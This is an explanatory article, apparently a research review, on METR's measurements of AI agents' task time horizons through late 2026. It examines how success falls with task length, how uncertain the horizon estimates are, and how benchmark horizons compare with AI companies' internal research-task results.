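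Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, this forecast looked much too conservative. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The scale had no upper limit in principle, but the supply of long tasks was limited. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less.

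### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and development in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It gives no success rate for those tasks, so a week isn't necessarily the models' 50% horizon.

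A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is just over half the seven months of the original trend. It falls between the January 2026 figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the update supports the faster recent pace but doesn't show further acceleration.

If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, they would reach 167 hours in the spring of 2027, about a year before the earliest date in the original forecast. Even starting from 5.3 hours, the low end of that model's interval, they would reach 167 hours in the second half of 2027. METR might not be able to measure such a horizon, because it would need tasks that take people several weeks.

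The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended work. According to Faisal, METR mostly estimated the human times instead of measuring them. This allows the suite to include long tasks without paying people to spend weeks on them, but it also means that a task's size is now often an expert's guess. If the experts guess twice the true time for every task, every horizon doubles. The growth rate stays the same unless the proportional error changes with task length.

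Testers can compare models without guessing how long people would take by using an optimization task, where the goal is to get the best score possible. They can compare models with people, or with each other, even after every model could pass a simple threshold. METR relied on such a task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in September, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. The task is named after a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, mainly because of its performance on the speedrun and information from Anthropic.

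The November update also adds a capability index, which METR calls the MCI. Capability indexes put models on a common scale without translating their scores into human time. Nguyen and Fithian describe the trade-off for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks. It doesn't need a human time for each task, so it can draw on much more data, but its scores lack the everyday meaning of a two-hour horizon. An index is therefore most useful where human times are missing or unreliable, as they increasingly are for the longest tasks.

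### Tasks that a program can't score

Everything so far depends on a program being able to decide whether an answer is right, but much of research can't be checked this way. For example, no program can check whether a new research direction is promising, and it may take people months to find out. Companies can also train models directly on tasks with checkable answers by rewarding the answers that pass, so progress on these tasks might be faster than on work that requires judgment.

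METR included some tasks of this second kind in the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

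Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, while every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than the standard METR would require to use a design itself.

These results don't yield a time horizon. METR has only a few such tasks, and a success curve needs many, spread over a wide range of human times. The curve would also need a pass mark that different judges apply in the same way. For now, the evidence shows that the best models have improved at designing evaluations over the past year, but not how quickly they are catching up with people.

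## Why success falls as tasks grow

The simplest explanation for why an agent's success rate drops on longer tasks is that they have more steps, and every step is another chance to make a mistake. A time horizon doesn't show what causes the drop.

### A constant chance of failure

Suppose a task has n steps and a system gets each one right with probability s. Suppose also that mistakes are independent and that a single one ruins the attempt. The system then completes the task with probability s^n. Its boundary at reliability level q is the n at which s^n equals q, which is

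n = ln q / ln s

When s, the chance of getting a single step right, is 99%, the 50% boundary is about 69 steps. Raising s to 99.9% moves the boundary to about 693 steps, ten times as many, because the error rate per step falls to a tenth. Stricter reliability levels are still hard to meet, since even with s at 99.9%, the 99% boundary is only 10 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A system has to raise s from 99% to 99.5% to double its 50% boundary from 69 steps to 138. The next doubling takes only another quarter of a percentage point. A benchmark of single steps would show smaller and smaller gains while the 50% boundary kept doubling.

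### The half-life of an AI agent

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's software tasks, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord observed that a constant hazard explained METR's data well. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and the half-life equals its 50% horizon h. The chance of completing a task of t minutes is

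p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The half-life equals the 50% horizon and is the only adjustable number, so it determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon 1/69 as long.

METR has published both 50% and 80% horizons, so anyone can check the first prediction.

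| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 52 min | 32 min | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 280 min | 63 min | 0.07 |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are the ones METR first reported in February 2026. After METR corrected a calculation error in March, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 hours. The constant-hazard model would still predict an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, far above 63 minutes.

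No single pair is conclusive, because the margins of error are wide. *tdko's shortform* gives the 95% interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon as 8 to 65 minutes, which includes the predicted 44. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* puts even that model's 50% horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. But all four measured values are lower than predicted, as were the 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models. Because the models share most of their test tasks, this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate tests.

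The success curves are flatter than a constant hazard would produce. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR attributing that model's short 80% horizon to its flatter curve. The model's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope β (the drop in log-odds per doubling of human time) of about 0.41, and the original pair for Opus 4.6 implies about 0.37, compared with the usual 0.6 or so. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), when most models' slopes on a benchmark are below 0.25, human time predicts success too weakly for a time horizon to mean much.

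Compared with a constant hazard, a flatter curve predicts more success on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones. Claude Opus 4.5's fitted curve predicts about 31% success on tasks that take a person about 19 hours, four times its 50% horizon, while a constant hazard predicts 6%. But the fitted curve puts the model's 99% horizon at about 7 seconds, while a constant hazard puts it at 4 minutes. METR's data can't confirm either 99% horizon, and a user who needs that level of reliability shouldn't rely on the 4-minute figure.

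### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Ord gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has a second adjustable number, k:

p(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard at all times (a larger λ here) but about the same k. A k of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon about 15% of the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the measured ratios than the 32% that a constant hazard gives.

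Ord treats the Weibull curve as tentative because METR's logistic curve fits slightly better. In one comparison, the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is a twentieth of the logistic estimate, and Ord concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain".

The hazard may fall because an agent gets past the hard part of a task and then becomes more dependable, but it can also fall because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The agent succeeds on about 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. So 55% of attempts seem to fail in the first hour, and only 21% of the rest in the second. The hazard is constant within every task, but by the second hour nearly all the surviving attempts are on easy tasks.

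Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao shows that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce a logistic curve exactly whenever the curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. All four pairs in the table meet that condition. A mixture of tasks with rising hazards can also reproduce the curve. In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard, Zhao got a Weibull k of 0.53, which Hamilton would have interpreted as a steeply declining hazard.

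The comparison with people has the same weakness, probably in a more serious form. METR's human results combine many contractors of different ability, while each model's results come from one system. That mix of ability would lower the human k even if no contractor became more reliable during a task.

### Carrying out a plan without having to make one

Sinha and colleagues studied long tasks made up of easy, countable steps. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the prompt, so any failures had to come from mistakes in carrying out the instructions.

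With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% task success rate within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Reaching 50% at turn 15 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn, so the model must have become less accurate as the task went on.

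The researchers also scored each turn separately, giving credit for adding the new number correctly even if the old total was wrong. Accuracy on single turns still fell, so mistakes carried over from earlier totals did not explain the whole decline. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text caused some of the decline. The models did worse when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes may be likely to continue with more of them.

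Larger models were more accurate over long tasks, but they were no better at handling errors in the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a history with no errors, but they also became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning. They were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, and the set-up removed earlier reasoning from the history, so the models may have been treating each turn as a new problem. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from another possible explanation, that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, had made them less likely to continue a pattern.

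Sinha and colleagues then put all the words into a single turn and searched for the most words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. Reasoning models from 2025 did far better. The last column below shows their results as error rates, calculated with the constant-failure formula.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
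|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These error rates are only a rough guide, because a reasoning model can check its sum before answering and can add the numbers in separate groups instead of one long chain. The task is also much simpler than real work, where a plan may have several correct versions and some steps are much harder than others. However, Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including an online shopping task.

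### How the decline depends on model size

If the chance of failure is the same at every step, the success rate should decay exponentially as tasks grow. Laber and colleagues found roughly this pattern in September 2026 on all four tasks they gave to DeepSeek-R1-Distill models: adding lists of numbers, checking whether brackets matched, deciding whether a string had an odd or even number of ones, and finding the number at a given position in a list. On addition, the decay scale was 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, which corresponds to errors on about 3.7% and 0.27% of the numbers added.

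Two studies found that larger models can handle longer tasks, but only one reported diminishing returns. In Laber and colleagues' study, the largest model has 47 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its decay scale on addition is only 14 times as long. Doubling the parameters multiplied the scale by about 1.6. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign of diminishing returns in the number of turns that larger models could complete. The studies used different tasks and model families, and Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes in a family, too few to establish a formula.

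The exponential fit is limited evidence for step-by-step failure, because the two statistical models that Laber and colleagues compared both assumed exponential decay. They differed only in the success rate on extremely large instances. Finding one number in a list needn't involve a chain of dependent steps, although an AI model may count through the list. Success on that task still fell as the list grew, so some of the decline could come from having more irrelevant numbers in the prompt.

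### Errors that accumulate to a threshold

Some success curves stay near 100% and then drop sharply, as in the dispute over puzzle collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* explains this without assuming that reasoning breaks down. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. If the model gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens, the small errors add up as the text grows. They don't change the output until their total is large enough to make a wrong token win. For a task that requires processing c tokens, the formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and q, which is roughly the number of directions in which an error can push the output. (This q is not a reliability level.) When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

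accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this curve with a constant failure rate when both give a 50% boundary of 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant failure rate | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

The 99% boundary would be about 39 steps with accumulating errors and a single step with a constant failure rate.

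The study tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula usually fitted the results well, while a constant failure rate did not. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed even though the models didn't need to work out a strategy. The good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, because the formula has one more adjustable number than a constant failure rate, and a version in which errors partly cancel out fitted about as well.

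More direct evidence comes from changing the prompt. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them. This labeled each digit with its place, which should make it easier to attend to the right one. With this prompt, Flash outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given an ordinary prompt. The new prompt also changed the method of calculation, so the labels may not fully explain the result.

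The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, as accuracy varied erratically with length. It did fit after the researchers told the model exactly which procedure to follow. They suspect the model had been using different methods for different lengths, which would also explain why some success curves dip and recover.

The drop in Dai and Fan's counting tests was also far too sharp for a constant failure rate. At a constant rate, accuracy would fall from 80% to 20% over a range twice as long as a model's counting capacity, but the actual range was only a tenth as long as that capacity. So random slips at a steady rate can't be the main reason that models lose count. METR's curves fall more gradually than they would at a constant rate, partly because software tasks of the same length differ so much.

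### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In all these formulas, one serious error makes the whole attempt fail. That is true of a puzzle answer in which every move has to be legal, but a programmer or an agent can run the code, see that it fails and fix it.

Suppose a system makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes without introducing new ones. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an unrepaired mistake, and the task length at which the system succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Repairing 99% of mistakes would raise it to about 6,900. Catching and repairing more mistakes can therefore extend the tasks a system can handle as much as making fewer mistakes can.

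If the agent repairs the same share of mistakes throughout a task, its success rate still falls exponentially with task length, just more slowly. An agent with an exponential success curve may therefore still be correcting some of its mistakes. Repair makes the hazard fall during a task only if the agent gets better at repair as it works, perhaps because it comes to understand the code. The agent could also get worse at repair, since a mistake from the first hour may be hard to find in the tenth.

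Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns from the history reduced self-conditioning, and that telling models to check their own answers didn't fully remove it. Taking a majority vote among several answers only slightly increased the number of steps models could complete. If a model got 99% of steps right and mistakes were independent, a vote among three attempts at every step would raise the 50% boundary from 69 steps to about 2,300. Voting only on the final answer helps less. The study's main accuracy measure doesn't count corrections of earlier mistakes, so it can't be used to estimate how much repair would help.

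### Evidence that separates the explanations

The success curve alone can't be used to distinguish a falling hazard from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, but running the same task twice helps. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a 30-minute task carry as much risk as one attempt at an equally difficult 60-minute task, so the chance that both attempts succeed should match the success rate of single attempts at tasks twice as long. The matching tasks will be less than twice as long if the hazard rises during a task, and more than twice as long if it falls.

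Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. Among models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the results suggested a rising hazard for all five in the 2025 suite and nine of ten in the January 2026 suite. But this pattern held for only three of five models when Zhao compared runs made at different times, and for none of the ten when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people on.

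Success might fall as tasks grow because agents become more likely to fail as they work, or because longer tasks are harder from the first minute. Even a clear pattern in METR's data couldn't separate these explanations, because the data contain only the final outcome of each run and every task has just one length.

Zhao built a task with a 24-step version and a 48-step version. The model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies and adds, using values from two lists. The first 24 steps are the same in both versions. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 when 24 more steps followed. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

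The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, these added only 144 tokens, far fewer than researchers usually associate with long-context problems. Asking for more steps from lists of the same length made little difference to Qwen3-8B's accuracy but lowered gpt-oss-20b's by about 11 points. So s depends on the length of the whole task as well as on the model and the kind of step.

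The hazard rose within runs too. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B's success rate on all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than expected from its success on the first 24 if the hazard were constant. When Zhao supplied the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. Splitting a long job at points where someone can verify the intermediate result might therefore prevent many failures, although Zhao couldn't tell whether the shorter lists or the removal of the model's earlier reasoning lowered the error rate.

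These experiments covered two open models and one kind of arithmetic, so they don't show that software agents fail for the same reasons. Testers who already repeat their software evaluation runs could check this without much extra work. They would need tasks of different lengths that begin in the same way, and a record of whether each run was still correct at a fixed point.

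## How far the time horizon can be trusted

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the method's main authors said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Errors come from the small number of tasks, the shape of the fitted curve and the human completion times, and applying the result to other kinds of work adds more. Many of these errors raise or lower all the horizons together, so they affect the growth rate less than they affect any single estimate.

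### Too few long tasks

The choice of tasks is the largest source of error, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). This choice often shifts a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The suite's 228 tasks are spread across lengths from one second to 30 hours, so a few unusual tasks at one length can have a large effect.

In 2025 the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. A critic who pointed this out in December 2025 used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. The model solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of those that take two to four, which lowered its horizon to about an hour. The longer group had only about six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so the model may have been bad at those contests but capable of other three-hour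 work.

Thomas Kwa of METR, replying to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), explained that good tasks are expensive, so the team made the fewest that would give acceptable error bars. That was reasonable for measuring growth over six years, but it left too few tasks to tell two recent models apart.

By February 2026 the shortage was at the very top of the scale, so the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks it has made public, about 15% of the suite. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

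Nearly all of the fall came from four machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its runs on them, compared with 0 to 50% for Opus 4.5. Memorising published solutions would produce the same pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. It is more likely that four tasks can add several hours to a horizon.

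### The shape of the curve

METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail easy ones. If the curve predicts 99.9% and the model achieves 90%, the fitting program reduces the mismatch by flattening the curve. A flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so there are no failures on such tasks to lower the curve's predictions at long task lengths.

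A model can do better on short tasks and no worse on longer ones, yet get a shorter 50% time horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The calculation error that METR corrected in March 2026 came from an extra term in the fitting formula, which penalized steep curves and inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

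The best of METR's alternatives at predicting results it hadn't seen was a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model. Nguyen and Fithian took this version as their starting point in October 2026 and reanalysed all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their first statistical model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log2(t))

where α is the ability of one AI system, and all the systems share β and f. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line, so that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never fall.

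The second model uses item response theory. It gives each task its own difficulty, which human completion time predicts only roughly, and allows tasks from the same family to be easier or harder together. It also takes into account that repeated runs on a task usually agree, so six runs on one task provide much less information than one run on each of six different tasks.

To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions on four measures of error, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both new models did better than the baseline on all 12 scores. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, and some of these systems' new horizons were outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, all three curves were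 nearly the same, so the study corrects the middle of METR's chart but leaves its most recent points almost unchanged.

### What a longer horizon means

The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take people 25 minutes were only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that take people 3 minutes. Outside this range, f is close to a straight line.

Nguyen and Fithian use this result to examine two conditions for a meaningful time horizon. One is predictiveness, which means that human time predicts whether an AI system will succeed. Suppose system A has a horizon of 4 minutes and system B has one of 15. If B is only slightly more likely than A to complete either a 4-minute or a 15-minute task, its horizon is almost four times as long but its ability is hardly greater. Human time predicted success well over the whole suite, but only weakly for tasks between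 2 and 30 minutes.

The other condition is comparability, which means that equal ratios represent equal improvements. Increases from 3 minutes to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold and look identical on METR's chart, but the first takes a much smaller improvement in the AI system because of the flat region.

The chart may still be a good record of ability. After rescaling, the abilities from the second model matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is an exact match), and more closely than the study's own horizons did. An estimate of ability depends on results from every task, so one flat stretch has little influence on it. The chart is therefore probably more reliable for judging how fast systems are improving than for the literal number of minutes it gives.

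Nobody knows what f looks like beyond 30 hours. Cotra suspects that very long tasks are often several shorter ones put together, since a team can divide up a month of software work but not an hour of debugging. If so, f could become flat again. A system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then be able to work on projects of almost any length, and a small gain in ability would greatly increase its horizon. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

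### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, but METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of 3 of the true value, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of 4. Random errors like these inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones whose times are too high.

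One way to estimate the effect is to add more random error to the task times, see how much the horizon changes, and extrapolate back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, this cut the 50% horizon by 36%. The method isn't very dependable, because adding about as much error as the data already contain raised the horizon by between 0% and 150%. A simpler check, which counted every task over eight hours as exactly eight hours, reduced recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

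METR's results for Opus 4.6 show how these choices add up:

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | About 70 min |
| Same steepness for every model | About 8 h 20 min | About 95 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | About 50 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 76 min |
| Private tasks only, with adjusted times | 5 h 20 min | 61 min |

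All five 50% horizons fall within the original interval, though the last is barely inside it. The true figure isn't necessarily below 12 hours, because accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the estimate again.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the full calculation. Random errors widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%. But a systematic error, with all the timings off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 or 28 hours.

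The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate depends only on the ratios between horizons, so it is still correct if every horizon is 2.3 times too long. An error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the times for long tasks are too short and growth has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

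The note for METR argues that even an error in the times for the longest tasks would hardly affect the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. GPT-2's 2 seconds and Opus 4.6's 12 hours are about 14 doublings apart, so a twofold error would change the total by one doubling, or 7%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 are fewer than four doublings apart, so the same error would change the recent growth by more than a quarter. The note acknowledges that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because it never timed people on most of its longest tasks.

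### Other kinds of work

The level of the time horizon is uncertain by a factor of two or more within software, and it varies far more between kinds of work. In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. For many of them, METR had only a model's overall score, so it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as in its own suite.

Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were far shorter and about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. One cause of the shorter horizons was inaccurate mouse clicks, which accounted for 75% of the failures examined in OSWorld, one of these benchmarks. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

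On some tasks, length hardly predicts success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this trend would give it a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of its ability. A question about a long film can be as simple as one about a short clip, so a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions, counting only the parts of each video needed for the answer, and still found no clear relationship between length and success.

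Video length is a poor substitute for the time a task takes a person, because a person can skip to the relevant scene. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, even though price seems a better substitute than video length. METR has no explanation for this.

Mertens and colleagues (April 2026) raise a more serious problem. They collected thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the time a task takes a human only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant work. An ability score could still be useful in these occupations, but it wouldn't translate into hours of human work.

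Even in software, the result depends on how the work is judged. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects first that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

In the benchmark SWE-bench, models fix real bugs in open-source projects. Human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed its tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If half of an agent's passing work were unacceptable at every task length, even a perfect test score would mean only 50% success, and its 50% horizon would be close to zero. That isn't a fair estimate of the agents' ability, because people's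 changes also get rejected, but it shows that a horizon depends on how success is defined.

METR doesn't expect to remove this bias completely. Its scorable tasks will overstate real ability unless they are more realistic than the ones companies use to train their models, and the note for METR calls such tasks hard to make.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed, without help, the research tasks its staff gave them. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

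A success rate of 46% in this range suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Two days later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public model in METR's November tests had a horizon of 27 hours, about twelve times as long.

The writer Ramez Naam considers gaps like this one proof that the horizon charts are badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success, where the gap is much larger. For September 1, Naam puts the best model's benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, and implies internal horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes. When each company's internal horizon is compared with the benchmark horizon of its own models, the ratios are 33 and 41. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between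 June and October than the METR trend would predict.

Naam's 26.7 hours is a conversion from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement, and is well beyond the task lengths that METR's older suite could measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's published data as of October, gives an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the highest in the list. That is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This probably understates the gap, because the Mythos figure dates from the spring.

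An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but researchers in a company can easily ask for something impossible or describe a task badly. If 15% of their requests could not be completed, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% could not be completed, it would have to succeed on all the others.

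The two sets of human times may not mean the same thing either. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced staff, and METR's contractors would take 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own code, a task estimated at two hours could take a contractor 10 to 36 hours. That difference would be enough to explain the whole gap at 50% success, and much of the gap at 80% when the comparison uses each company's own models.

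OpenAI's figures also don't clearly support the claim of slow progress. A rise from 23% to 46% increases the log-odds of success by about 1.05. In METR's data, each doubling of the time a task takes a human lowers the log-odds by roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so the rise equals 1.7 to 2.6 doublings of the time horizon in seven months. That is one doubling every 2.7 to 4 months, in line with METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. The estimate is rough because staff may have given the agents different kinds of tasks in October than in March.

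Naam is right about the practical point. A manager who gave an AI system three days of research work because its time horizon was 27 hours would usually be disappointed.

### Level, ranking and trend

The absolute length of a time horizon is its least trustworthy part. It is uncertain by a factor of two or more on METR's own tasks, and can be wrong by a factor of a hundred on other work. A figure such as "12 hours" is best treated as a result on one set of well-defined software tasks.

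Rankings are more reliable, at least when the gap is large, because estimates for models tested on the same tasks share many errors. Even so, the note for METR advises against caring whether a new model is 10 or 20% ahead of the previous best. The order can also depend on the success rate chosen. Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.6 well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% success (12.0 hours against 6.4) but behind it at 80% (70 minutes against 90). The intervals overlap at both levels, so the data don't show which model is better.

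The growth in time horizons so far is the best-supported result. It holds when different curves are fitted and when different human completion times are used, and METR found exponential or faster growth in every domain where it could measure a trend. The exact pace is less certain, since it changed when METR enlarged its task suite. The recent acceleration may be limited to certain fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

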